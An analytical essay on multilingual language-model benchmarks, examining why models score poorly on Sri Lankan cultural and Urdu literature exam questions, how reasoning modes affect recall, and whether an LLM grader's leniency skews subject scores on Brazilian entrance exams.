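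Claude's accuracy was 39.43% on the cultural subset and 67.65% on the whole test. GPT-4o's was 39.12% on the subset and 62.95% on the whole test. The whole test includes the subset, so the gaps between cultural questions and the rest are larger than these differences. Claude answered about 4,765 of the 7,044 questions correctly, including about 634 of the 1,608 cultural ones. It therefore answered about 4,131 of the other 5,436 correctly, or 76%.

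| Model | Cultural subset | All other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.4% | 76.0% | 36.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 70.0% | 30.9 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28.1% | 46.3% | 18.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B-chat | 30.0% | 44.5% | 14.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B-chat | 26.4% | 26.4% | 0.0 points |

The weaker models show smaller differences because they scored close to chance on the cultural questions and only modestly above it on the rest. Llama scored close to chance on both, so its lack of a difference does not mean that it handled Sri Lankan culture as well as science. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the smaller Haiku by 30 points on the ordinary questions but by only 11 on the cultural ones. Corrected for lucky guesses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the cultural subset was only about a fifth to a quarter of the questions.

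Claude's 66% humanities average combines a very poor result on the cultural questions with a very good one on the rest. Claude correctly answered about 2,509 of the 3,816 questions in the humanities and language domains. Most of the cultural subset comes from these two domains. Assuming all of it does, removing it leaves about 1,875 correct answers to 2,208 questions, or 85%, compared with 70% in the other four domains combined. Apart from the cultural questions, humanities and language were therefore probably Claude's best subjects. GPT-4o shows the same pattern, with 77% on the remaining humanities and language questions and 65% in the other four domains.

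Religion subjects probably account for much of the good result. Pramodya and colleagues report that models tended to do best in Buddhism, Christianity, Islam, citizenship and health, and worse in history, drama and the Sinhala language. Within the cultural subset, Claude was relatively strong on Buddhist concepts and Sinhala, and weak on traditional music, drama and history.

They suggest that the religion questions require less analysis and more factual knowledge, but their own examples from the cultural subset also test factual knowledge. One asks which of four inscriptions contains the rules for internal trade in ancient Sri Lanka, and another asks for the meaning of *aluhan wadima*. A more plausible explanation is the amount people have written about each subject. Buddhism, Christianity and Islam have enormous literatures in many languages, while Sri Lankan theatre and dance have a much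 smaller one, much of it in Sinhala. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody has measured how much text exists on each subject.

The hand-picked subset covers knowledge particular to Sri Lanka or to Sinhala, which is narrower than cultural sensitivity as Singh and colleagues define it. Their annotators labelled every sampled MMLU item on world religions culturally sensitive, so the questions on which Claude scored 76% must include many such items. The good results in religion therefore mean that cultural sensitivity in this broader sense does not separate the questions models answer well from those they answer badly.

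Of the four explanations for a low score, weak general command of Sinhala fits Claude's results on the subset least well, because Claude answered three quarters of the other questions correctly and those are in Sinhala too. Old farming terms and dance vocabulary are an exception, since knowing the word is much the same as knowing the custom. Pramodya and colleagues did not test English versions or a reasoning mode, so it is unclear whether Claude had never learned the facts or had learned them but could not produce them in Sinhala.

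The way the cultural questions were selected could exaggerate the difference. The paper describes the selection rule only briefly and reports no agreement rate between annotators. People looking for questions that seem especially Sri Lankan may pick obscure ones, which pupils might also find difficult. Grade level is not the main reason for the difference, because Claude scored 57.9% on hard humanities questions overall, more than 18 points above its score on the cultural subset. But difficulty also varies within each grade, and without pupils' results nobody can tell whether the cultural questions are unusually difficult for people.

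Pramodya and colleagues see complementary strengths in the two best models, Claude and GPT-4o, because GPT-4o did comparatively well on music and history. GPT-4o correctly answered 241 questions that Claude missed, including 109 in history and 48 in drama and theatre. If these counts refer to the cultural subset, as seems likely, they are weak evidence of complementary strengths. Claude missed about 974 questions in that subset, and blind guessing would get between 195 and 244 of them right. Llama-3.1, which scored near chance throughout, got 190 of them right.

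### Negated and multi-part questions

Sri Lankan examiners often make a question harder by asking for the false statement, as in the question about Kandyan murals. If a model overlooks the "not", several options look correct. To measure the effect, Pramodya and colleagues searched the questions for Sinhala words such as those for "false" and "wrong". The published percentages are consistent with about 245 such questions, or 3.5% of the test.

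| Model | Negated | Not negated | Multi-part | Not multi-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4% | 67.7% | 57.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 62.9% | 53.1% | 64.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 32.7% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-chat | 25.3% | 41.8% | 34.1% | 41.9% |

Pramodya and colleagues single out GPT-4o as the only model that coped well with negation, but it answered only about three more negated questions correctly than Claude. Its score fell less on these questions mainly because it did worse than Claude on everything else. The paper's search for negated questions was also crude, because its listed phrases omit the ordinary "is not" of the mural question. Some negated questions therefore probably ended up in the comparison group.

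Newer models still make mistakes on negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the first version correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. These were open questions, and a list of options might make the "not" easier to notice, so the rates do not apply directly to multiple-choice exams.

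Multi-part questions make up 9.8% of SinhalaMMLU. One lists five events and asks which two belong to the reign of King Vasabha, with four pairs of events as options. A pupil who knows that Vasabha founded the Lambakarna dynasty can rule out two of the pairs but needs a second fact to choose between the other two. A model will do worse on such a question even if it only tests recall, because the model has to recall more facts.

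Neither multi-part nor negated questions can account for much of the difference between domains. If every multi-part question were in the humanities, they would make up a fifth of that domain and lower Claude's score there by a little over two points. Under the same assumption, negated questions would lower it by less than one point. Both estimates are generous, since examiners may use these formats more in the higher grades, where models do worse regardless of format.

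### Later results

New results on SinhalaMMLU are scarce, partly because the full test is hard to get. According to de Silva's regularly updated *Survey on Publicly Available Sinhala Natural Language Processing Tools and Research* (2019), only about 1,900 of the questions are public. Researchers have to request the rest, and the license forbids publishing modified versions.

Jainam Shah later made *HelaLM-4B* by further training Google's Gemma 3 4B on 34,667 Sinhala examples. In blind comparisons, judges preferred the new version's answers 277 times out of 300. On 1,000 SinhalaMMLU questions, however, accuracy rose only from 40.6% to 42.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The training greatly improved the model's written Sinhala but added little to its knowledge, as one would expect if it mainly lacked facts. There is no breakdown by domain. Gemma's original 40.6% was about what Qwen2.5-72B-chat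 had scored on the full test, although Gemma has roughly one eighteenth of the parameters. The near-chance scores of most open models in the original study are therefore a poor guide to newer models.

Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, adapted 491 of the exam questions into a task where a model decides which of two statements is justifiable by Sri Lankan values. They added 509 new scenarios to make a 1,000-item test in Sinhala and English. They found that newer or larger models were not necessarily reliable on the test, especially in Sinhala. The test measures judgments about values, so it cannot show whether newer models know more about Sri Lankan drama or history.

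De Silva and Ranathunga (2026) tested practical local knowledge in *Sinhala Physical Common Sense Reasoning Dataset for Global PIQA*. They wrote 110 two-option questions, most of them set in Sri Lanka, on matters such as food, farming, games and how to climb a coconut tree. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini got 71 right, or 64.5%, where guessing would give 50%. It tended to translate the Sinhala into English before answering, and some of its errors began in the translation. It got one question wrong because it took *bath kolaya*, the thin plastic sheet in which Sri Lankans wrap a packet of rice, to be a banana leaf, which people used before plastic arrived. On another question it mistook *dan*, a small wild fruit with a seed that people throw away, for the seed of a jackfruit, which nobody eats raw. That error led it to the right answer, which the test counted as correct.

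## Urdu exams: a large gap between science and humanities

A similar collection of exam questions from Pakistan gives a much clearer result than the Sri Lankan one. In June 2026, Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues published *UrduMMLU*, a native benchmark of 26,389 four-option questions in Urdu, which more than 230 million people speak. They tested 30 language models, and nearly every model that scored above chance did best in STEM and worst in the humanities. The gap between STEM and humanities scores ranged from 12 to 38 points among the eight large open models and six proprietary ones.

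### The questions

The questions cover 26 subjects, mostly at grade 9 to 12 level. About half of them (13,630) come from exam-preparation websites that publish the answers. The other 12,759 come from exam papers without answer keys, so two annotators independently answered each one. Tabassum and colleagues kept a question only if both annotators chose the same option and neither flagged a problem or felt unsure. Of 17,565 exam questions, 14,459 passed, and removing duplicates reduced the number further. Where both annotators gave a usable answer, they disagreed about a tenth of the time.

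This procedure probably made the questions in the exam half easier and less local than those in the original exams. Annotators could use Google or Wikipedia and aimed to spend 15 to 30 seconds per question. Under the guidelines, they were supposed to mark a question as unsure, which removed it, if a minute of searching did not settle the answer or if it needed specialist knowledge such as obscure regional history. They were also supposed to flag "hyper-local trivia". Models would probably have scored even lower on the local subjects if those questions had stayed in.

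Some of the answer keys are likely to be wrong. The annotators also checked the websites' answers, but the paper gives no error rate for those answers. During the clean-up, a program grouped questions with nearly the same wording and options. At most 1,536 groups can have held more than one question, and Tabassum and colleagues discarded 820 of them because their answers conflicted. Some of the conflicts must have been between different questions that looked alike, such as two about different poets, but others were presumably mistakes in the keys. This check could not catch mistakes in questions without a near-duplicate.

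The humanities domain has six subjects: Urdu literature, Urdu language, Urdu grammar, Islamic studies, ethics and fine arts. The three Urdu subjects supply 83% of its questions. The domain doesn't include history, and Pakistan studies, a school subject about the country's history, geography and politics, counts as a social science.

A literature question asks which subject the poet Khwaja Dil Muhammad taught. A chemistry question asks which product of crude oil serves as jet fuel (kerosene). Both test recall, and both are short, like nearly all the questions. Questions average 42 characters in the humanities and 46 in STEM, so long passages can't explain the lower humanities scores here, though they might in MMLU.

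### Mostly a gap in literature

Tabassum and colleagues ran each model twice, once with instructions in English and once with instructions in Urdu. The questions stayed in Urdu both times. The table gives the results with Urdu instructions for four of the strongest models. (The sizes of the smaller subjects follow from the published percentages.)

| Subject | Questions | Gemini-3.5-Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
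|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All STEM | 5,113 | 97.75% | 97.40% | 96.26% | 97.36% |
| All humanities | 10,982 | 85.49% | 74.29% | 72.87% | 67.30% |
| Islamic studies | 1,485 | 94.95% | 91.45% | 91.65% | 91.58% |
| Fine arts | 148 | 89.19% | 89.86% | 84.46% | 85.81% |
| Ethics | 228 | 89.04% | 89.47% | 87.72% | 85.53% |
| Urdu grammar | 755 | 88.87% | 81.06% | 85.17% | 78.28% |
| Urdu language | 2,507 | 89.35% | 79.46% | 81.13% | 76.51% |
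| Urdu literature | 5,859 | 80.76% | 65.86% | 62.13% | 54.62% |

Urdu literature, which includes classical poetry, prosody and literary history, makes up more than half of the humanities questions and is by far the models' worst humanities subject. Weighting the six subjects equally would raise DeepSeek's humanities score from 67.3% to 78.7% and shrink its gap to STEM from 30 points to less than 19, so the uneven mix of questions accounts for over a third of the gap.

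The models did almost as well in Islamic studies as in science. They also did well in Pakistan studies, where DeepSeek scored 89.93% and Gemini 95.02%, even though the subject depends heavily on knowledge of one country. As in the Sri Lankan exams, the amount of writing on a subject may matter more than whether it is local. Much more has been written in English about Pakistan's history and politics than about the finer points of Urdu verse.

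General weakness in Urdu doesn't explain the gap well, because the same models correctly answer nine out of ten questions in science, religion and Pakistan studies. Weakness in literary Urdu is harder to rule out. Classical poems use words and constructions that a school chemistry paper doesn't, so a model may answer many factual questions about a poet correctly and still misinterpret a couplet.

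### Wrong keys and hard questions

Tabassum and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the models' training data, the mix of sources, the difficulty of the questions or the quality of the answer keys. They say their design "cannot isolate" these causes, but their tables narrow the possibilities.

Gemini and DeepSeek are practically equal in science, but Gemini is 18 points ahead in the humanities. Wrong answer keys should lower both models' scores by about the same amount, so they would not explain this gap even if every humanities question that Gemini missed had a wrong key.

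This argument may not hold if a model read the exam-preparation websites in training and memorized their keys, including the wrong ones. The exam papers had no keys to memorize, so separate scores for the website and exam-paper halves would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't report them. Gemini models may have had another small advantage, because Gemini 3 Flash transcribed the exam papers. If it replaced a blurred line of verse with the version it had learned in training, that question would be easier for a related model.

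Hard questions could separate two models that look equal on easy ones. Both models are near the ceiling in science, where a difference in ability barely shows. The difficulty formula from educational testing gives an idea of how large the effect could be. With *a* set to 1, it can be turned around to give

θ − *b* = ln(P / (1 − P)),

which is the distance between a model's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Gemini's distance is 3.77 in science and 1.77 in the humanities. If a single ability lay behind both domains, the humanities questions would have to be harder by 2.00 units. DeepSeek's distance in science is 3.61, so in the humanities it should be 1.61, which corresponds to a score of 83%. DeepSeek actually scored 67%.

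That result depends heavily on the few science questions the models got wrong. Suppose that 2% of the science questions have wrong answer keys and that both models were marked wrong on all of them. Gemini would then have answered 99.7% of the remaining questions correctly and DeepSeek 99.3%, which are quite different abilities on this scale. The same calculation would then predict a humanities score of about 70% for DeepSeek, close to its real score.

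Better evidence comes from pairs of models that rank in one order in STEM and the opposite order in the humanities. If only one ability mattered, harder questions could widen the gaps between models but couldn't reverse their order. DeepSeek beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 1.1 points in STEM and lost to it by 5.6 in the humanities. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B beat Meta's older Llama-3.3-70B by almost 13 points in STEM but finished slightly behind it in the humanities. Among small models, with English instructions, Qwen3-8B was 3.6 points ahead of Gemma-2-9B in STEM and 8 points behind in the humanities.

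Some difference between the models therefore affects their humanities scores but has little effect on their science scores. On the English MMLU, Paquin and Jain found that ability in STEM and ability in everything else were almost the same thing. The two differ more on the Urdu exams, and the obvious possible cause is how much Urdu literature, and writing about it, each company's training data contained. Simply adding more Urdu text may not be enough to improve literature scores, since two small models tuned for Urdu did worse in literature than a general model of the same size.

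### One model with and without reasoning

One model in Tabassum and colleagues' study provides an unplanned test of reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran with its reasoning mode off when the instructions were in English and on when they were in Urdu. The researchers exclude this model from their conclusions about the language of the instructions and draw no conclusions about reasoning, so what follows is an inference from their tables.

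Two things changed at once, so the comparison needs a control. For Qwen3.6-27B, a sister model, only the language of the instructions changed between the two runs. The last column of the table shows the change in its scores.

| Subject | 35B-A3B, reasoning off | 35B-A3B, reasoning on | Change | Change in 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 88.77% | 96.15% | +7.38 | +0.66 |
| Social sciences | 73.60% | 84.19% | +10.59 | +1.35 |
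| Humanities | 56.96% | 57.98% | +1.02 | −0.23 |
| Pakistan studies | 68.50% | 82.66% | +14.16 | +0.63 |
| Islamic studies | 79.12% | 81.82% | +2.70 | +0.33 |
| Urdu language | 62.74% | 64.30% | +1.56 | −0.68 |
| Urdu literature | 46.13% | 46.05% | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Changing the instructions changed the sister model's scores by about a point at most, so most of the larger gains probably came from reasoning. But one sister model is a weak control. GPT-5.4 also ran with matched settings, and its humanities score rose by 4.8 points when the instructions were in Urdu.

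Turning on the model's reasoning mode widened the gap between science and humanities scores from 32 points to 38. If poor reasoning had caused the low humanities score, the gap should have narrowed, so poor reasoning does not explain it, at least in this model.

The 14-point gain in Pakistan studies is more surprising than the gain in STEM, because questions about a country's history and constitution rarely need calculation. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already learned, especially rare ones. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for facts from popular ones. The most likely explanation is that Qwen had learned a good deal about Pakistan but could not recall it in Urdu without reasoning first.

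By the same logic, the flat score in literature suggests that Qwen never learned most of the missing facts. Two other results from Calderon and colleagues support this. When models could not produce an answer because a question reversed the order in which they had learned a fact, they could usually still pick the answer from a list. A multiple-choice exam already provides such a list, so the remaining errors are more likely to be gaps in knowledge. Model size also matters. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is not much smaller than this Qwen model, had failed to learn 23% of the Wikipedia facts, far more than the strongest models. Facts about minor Urdu poets are surely harder to find than facts in the English Wikipedia.

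The conclusion isn't certain, because reasoning can also lead a model to wrong answers. *Thinking to Recall* reports that when a model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. A model that recalls only part of a poet's life might invent the rest and then choose the option that fits. Such errors could have cancelled out real gains in literature. Reading the model's written reasoning could show whether this happened, which the scores alone can't.

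The measured gain from reasoning also depends on how subjects are grouped into domains. If Pakistan studies were counted as humanities, as history is in MMLU, the humanities gain would be about 3 points instead of 1.

Psychometrics, one of the social science subjects, doesn't fit this pattern. It consists largely of analogies, number series and logical patterns, where reasoning ought to help, yet Qwen's score rose only from 41.08% to 43.24%. No model reached 60%. GPT-5.4 scored 40.00% in psychometrics but 99.20% in mathematics, in the same language and the same run. A model that good at mathematics is unlikely to fail most number series from a school-level aptitude test. Faulty questions or answer keys therefore seem a more likely explanation than the conclusion Tabassum and colleagues draw, that models still struggle with abstract reasoning in Urdu. The subject has only 185 questions, so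 it hardly affects the domain scores.

### Other studies of where reasoning helps

Except in Pakistan studies, the Qwen result agrees with most earlier work. *To CoT or not to CoT?* collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers in which researchers had asked models to work step by step. Working this way raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. A few humanities questions benefit because of their format. MMLU's moral scenarios, for example, combine two judgments in one item, and a model does better when it can make them one at a time.

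Questions from Hong Kong show a similar division. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025) reports that step-by-step instructions lowered every model's average score on them. Several models still improved in STEM, where GPT-4o and two others gained more than five points when the instructions included a worked example. None improved in the humanities, which the paper attributes to a lack of local knowledge.

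*KMMLU* (2024), a benchmark of Korean exams, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. On a set of hard questions, answering step by step raised both models' scores in STEM but sharply lowered them in the humanities and social sciences. HyperCLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver, improved in every category, rising from 20.6% to 30.2% in the humanities and social sciences. Perhaps it knew enough about Korea for reasoning to help. But guessing would score 25%, so the model moved only from just below chance to just above it, which is weak evidence.

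Reasoning can even lower scores on everyday culture. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), instructions to reason step by step lowered models' scores by an average of 3.8 points on a test of Indonesian customs and 4.6 points on a test of Arab customs. Like the models in the Korean and Hong Kong studies, most of these were small and had no special training in reasoning, so they may just reason badly.

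Training a model to reason has a stronger effect in science. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined s1, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on worked solutions in English. On the STEM questions of Global-MMLU in Bengali, s1 scored 76.1%, compared with 56.5% for the original model. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 46 questions, in which case the gain is about nine answers. The training material also included biology and astronomy, so some of the improvement may come from new knowledge.

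Calderon and colleagues found large gains on plain factual questions when they switched reasoning on. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested increasing amounts of reasoning and found that more of it did not reliably improve accuracy on 1,000 short factual questions. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more false answers as they reasoned for longer. The two findings may be compatible, since a little reasoning may be enough for a model to recall a fact, and further reasoning may mostly give it more opportunity to reach a wrong answer.

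Current reasoning modes may also be poorly suited to recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added the phrase "think step-by-step" to questions for models that already reason by default. This raised recall in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia questions. The phrase did not help on mathematics, probably because the models had already learned to reason well about it through training on problems with checkable answers. A reasoning mode trained for recall might therefore do somewhat better on Urdu literature than Qwen's did, though a gain of about one point would close little of the 38-point gap.

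### Questions that need both facts and reasoning

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests factual knowledge and inference together, whereas most exam questions test one or the other. The benchmark has 2,610 questions in 14 languages about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. In one example, a model has to work out which Chinese festival falls in late August, recall its customs and the meanings of different flowers, and give suitable advice. The scenario is designed to omit hints that would let a model answer without the cultural knowledge.

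Gemini 2.5 Pro with full reasoning and web search had the best result, 44.48%. The table compares the settings that affect reasoning. A question counts as hard if at most four of the study's 15 combinations of model and settings answered it correctly, and as easy if ten or more did.

| Model and setting | All | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, little reasoning, web search | 39.27% | 15.49% | 55.71% | 87.66% |
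| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full reasoning, no search | 37.89% | 10.07% | 59.57% | 90.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full reasoning, web search | 44.48% | 18.47% | 65.71% | 92.55% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort, no search | 37.24% | 9.38% | 59.00% | 90.21% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort, no search | 37.59% | 10.28% | 57.71% | 91.28% |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning off, no search | 36.48% | 9.03% | 56.43% | 90.85% |
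| Claude Opus 4, reasoning on, no search | 36.70% | 9.44% | 56.00% | 91.49% |

More reasoning added 5.2 points to Gemini's score when it could also search the web. It added almost nothing for GPT-5 or Claude, which could not search. Lin and colleagues suggest that these two models cannot reason through complex cultural scenarios in several steps. Missing facts are a simpler explanation. Web search nearly doubled Gemini's score on the hard questions, from 10% to 18%, but added less than 2 points on the easy ones. Extra reasoning helped Gemini most on the medium questions. Reasoning may help only once the model has the facts, whether from memory or from a search. Running Gemini with little reasoning and no search would test this directly, but nobody did so.

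The comparison has other limits. GPT-5 still reasons at its low-effort setting, so its two rows compare less reasoning with more. Claude was allowed only 1,024 tokens of reasoning, or several hundred words. Search helped Gemini but made almost no difference for the Qwen models, which apparently used the search results poorly.

The low scores are a poor measure of how well models handle ordinary cultural questions, because Lin and colleagues selected for difficulty. If two or more of three older models answered a draft question correctly, annotators tried to make it harder, for instance by replacing Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there. They later dropped any question that all 15 combinations got right. This filtering also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because models are likely to be marked wrong on them. A check of 100 finished questions found no problems,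 but annotators for some languages, including Japanese and Korean, were not native speakers.

When Lin and colleagues also translated the questions into English, Gemini's score fell by 8 points, to 36.40%. Translation should have helped if weak language skills were limiting its score. Part of the reason for the drop may be that a question in Japanese is probably about Japan, and the translation removes that clue.

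### How easy is the science?

There are signs that the Urdu gap is wide because the science score is unusually high. Only 16 of the 5,113 STEM questions are labelled as grade 11 or 12. With so few advanced science questions, reweighting by school level, as was done for the Sri Lankan exams, would not help.

As a different check, Tabassum and colleagues compared nine subjects with the Urdu version of MMLU-ProX, a translation of MMLU-Pro into 29 languages. To make a correct guess equally likely on both tests, they cut each translated question to four options, the correct one and three wrong ones drawn at random, and averaged the results of five draws. The table shows the five science subjects for one model without reasoning and one with it.

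| Subject | Gemma-4-31B, native | Gemma-4-31B, translated | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with reasoning, native | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with reasoning, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 93.6% | 68.3% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Physics | 95.7% | 80.0% | 96.9% | 89.0% |
| Chemistry | 92.5% | 80.7% | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| Biology | 94.0% | 91.7% | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| Computer science | 94.4% | 93.9% | 96.5% | 94.8% |

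Gemma lost 25 points in mathematics, 16 in physics and 12 in chemistry on the translated questions. Bad translation is unlikely to be the main reason, because it should also have lowered Gemma's scores in biology and computer science, and Qwen's mathematics score, which did not change. The translated questions seem to require more calculation, which Gemma had to do without writing out any steps. They are also longer, with a median of 112 characters compared with 39 for the native questions. The native questions are more like the one about matrices in the paper's appendix, which asks only what the number of rows and columns is called.

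This makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap comes from easy science questions. Gemma averaged 94.0% on the five native science subjects, 82.9% on the translated ones, and 63.4% in the Urdu humanities. Replacing the native science questions with the translated ones would cut its gap from about 31 points to about 20, so easy science questions account for roughly a third of the gap. For Qwen with reasoning, the same replacement would cut the gap only from about 39 points to 36. Both sets of science questions are easy for a model that can calculate, but such a model still has trouble with Urdu literature.

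The estimate is rough because the two tests share no questions, some of the translated subjects are small (computer science has 62 questions), and the choice of MMLU-Pro as the standard for science is arbitrary. It also covers only the science questions. The literature questions may be very hard for pupils as well as for models. Their wording would not show this, since Paquin and Jain found that the structural complexity of MMLU's questions explained only about 7% of the variation in difficulty in STEM and less than 4% in other subjects. As with the Sri Lankan exams, there are no pupils' marks to compare with the models' scores.

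## Brazilian entrance exams: humanities score higher than mathematics

In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had 21 models write answers to questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Every model scored higher in history than in mathematics, whereas on the Urdu exams most models did best in science and worst in the humanities.

### The exams and the grader

The questions come from the second round of the 2022 to 2025 entrance exams at the University of Campinas and the University of São Paulo. Candidates in this round write out their answers, which range from short explanations to mathematical derivations. Santos and colleagues left out the long composition. The remaining 395 questions have 919 parts, and the models answered all but 39 parts, whose expected answers contain pictures.

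Another language model, Sabiá-4, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, graded the answers. Both universities publish the answers they expect. Sabiá-4 turned each expected answer into a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, then checked which criteria each model's answer met. An answer that meets *m* of *k* criteria scores 10 × *m*/*k*.

One example question is what ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, does in muscle contraction. The expected answer is that it provides the energy to detach the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. The three criteria on the checklist are the energy, the detachment and the names of the proteins. An answer that leaves out the detachment, which is the actual mechanism, still scores 6.67.

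### Scores by subject

The table averages the individual scores of all 21 models, then of the five weakest and the other sixteen separately.

| Subject | All 21 models | Five weakest | Other sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.29 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Physics | 7.42 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Chemistry | 7.70 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Portuguese | 7.96 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| Geography | 8.14 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Biology | 8.22 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
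| History | 8.32 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Sociology | 8.37 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Philosophy | 8.52 | 6.8 | 9.0 |

(The paper's scores by model average 8.22 in sociology, not 8.37.)

Biology scores close to history in the overall average and slightly higher among the sixteen stronger models, so the results don't divide simply into science and the humanities. The low scores are in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the subjects with the most calculation. The subjects also overlap, because Sabiá-4 gave each question an average of two subject labels. This probably makes the differences between subjects look smaller than they are.

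The five weakest models, all small and from 2024, account for more than half of the average gap between mathematics and history. They scored 2.3 points higher in history than in mathematics, compared with 0.6 points for the others. The gap narrowed quickly between two Alibaba models of similar size. Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.0 in mathematics and 7.7 in history, while the newer Qwen3-8B, which has a reasoning mode, scored 8.2 and 8.5.

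Four annotators also tagged each question with the abilities it requires. Questions tagged as needing Brazilian knowledge averaged 8.30, compared with 7.93 overall and 7.52 for those tagged as needing mathematical reasoning. Only 54 questions have the Brazilian tag, so Santos and colleagues advise caution. Most of the humanities questions are not specifically Brazilian, since history alone has 116 questions, more than twice the number with the tag.

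### Why the order differs from the Urdu exams

Models have far more Portuguese than Urdu to learn from. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, a survey of languages online, puts Portuguese at 3.16% of all web pages and Urdu at 0.83%. On the million most visited sites, the figures are 3.86% and 0.20%, a nineteenfold difference. These shares cover all text, so they don't measure how much exists on Brazilian history or Urdu poetry, but a language with more pages overall is likely to have more on almost any school subject.

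The science questions in the Brazilian exams are also harder for models. Those in *UrduMMLU* are mostly short tests of recall, whereas the Brazilian mathematics questions can require several steps of algebra or geometry, and a mistake in one step can make the later steps wrong. Mistakes can also carry over between parts of a question, because each model saw its own earlier answers when answering later parts.

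Pictures may add to the difficulty. More than half of the questions include a graph, map or diagram, which the models received as a description written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A description can easily omit a detail that a geometry problem depends on. Questions with pictures averaged 7.69, compared with 8.23 for those without. Even if every mathematics question had a picture and no history question did, this 0.54-point difference would explain only about half of the gap between the two subjects.

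The humanities questions also cover different subjects. Most of the Urdu ones are about Urdu literature, language and grammar. The closest Brazilian equivalent is Portuguese, the lowest-scoring subject outside mathematics, physics and chemistry. Among the sixteen stronger models, the Portuguese score is only 0.4 points higher than the mathematics score, so the Brazilian reversal would have looked much smaller if the humanities score had been based mainly on language and literature.

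Finally, the Brazilian answers are written and earn partial credit. A history answer that makes most of the expected points gets most of the marks, while a multiple-choice question gives no marks for partial knowledge. All these differences occur together, so comparing the two benchmarks cannot show how much each difference contributes.

### Could a lenient grader explain it?

An automatic grader might give a well-written history answer credit for a point it only comes close to making. A wrong number in a calculation is easier to spot. If the grader was more lenient in the humanities, that could partly explain the ranking of subjects.

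Santos and colleagues had two people check 200 of the grader's decisions, which covered five models' answers to 11 question parts. The reviewers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. The grader agreed with one of them 89.5% of the time and with the other 87.0%. Most of its errors were lenient.

Agreement between the grader and the first reviewer, corrected for chance, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Together with the 89.5%, this implies that the reviewer marked about 22% to 26% of the criteria as not met. At least half of the disagreements were lenient errors, so by a rough estimate the grader passed between a quarter and two fifths of the criteria that the reviewer had failed.

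A grader that was more lenient in some subjects than in others could create a gap between them, whereas equal leniency would narrow the gaps, much as guessing does on a multiple-choice test. Suppose the sixteen stronger models deserved 8.2 in both mathematics and history. A grader that made no mistakes in mathematics but wrongly passed a third of the criteria that the models failed in history would raise the history score to 8.8, the score in the table. The human check cannot rule this out, because 11 question parts are far too few to compare nine subjects.

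There is some evidence that writing style affects language models' grades more for essays than for mathematics or programming. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote correct answers with grammar errors, slang or non-native phrasing, and told two models to grade only the content. Essays still lost 0.3 to 1.9 points out of 10, whereas mathematics and programming answers lost at most 0.4. However, the models gave a single overall mark, which leaves more room for style to influence the result than a checklist does.

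A good answer key seems to help model graders considerably. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested models grading answers to Taiwanese exam questions with different amounts of guidance. When the graders had the official answer, removing the detailed criteria made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 7.4% of full marks and made the graders less consistent. With full guidance, longer answers gained no advantage. Sabiá-4 graded from criteria based on official answers, so it was probably less lenient than a grader with no key. But Lin also found that, whatever guidance the graders had, they gave almost identical marks to essays by six model configurations. Without human marks, it is unclear whether the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart.

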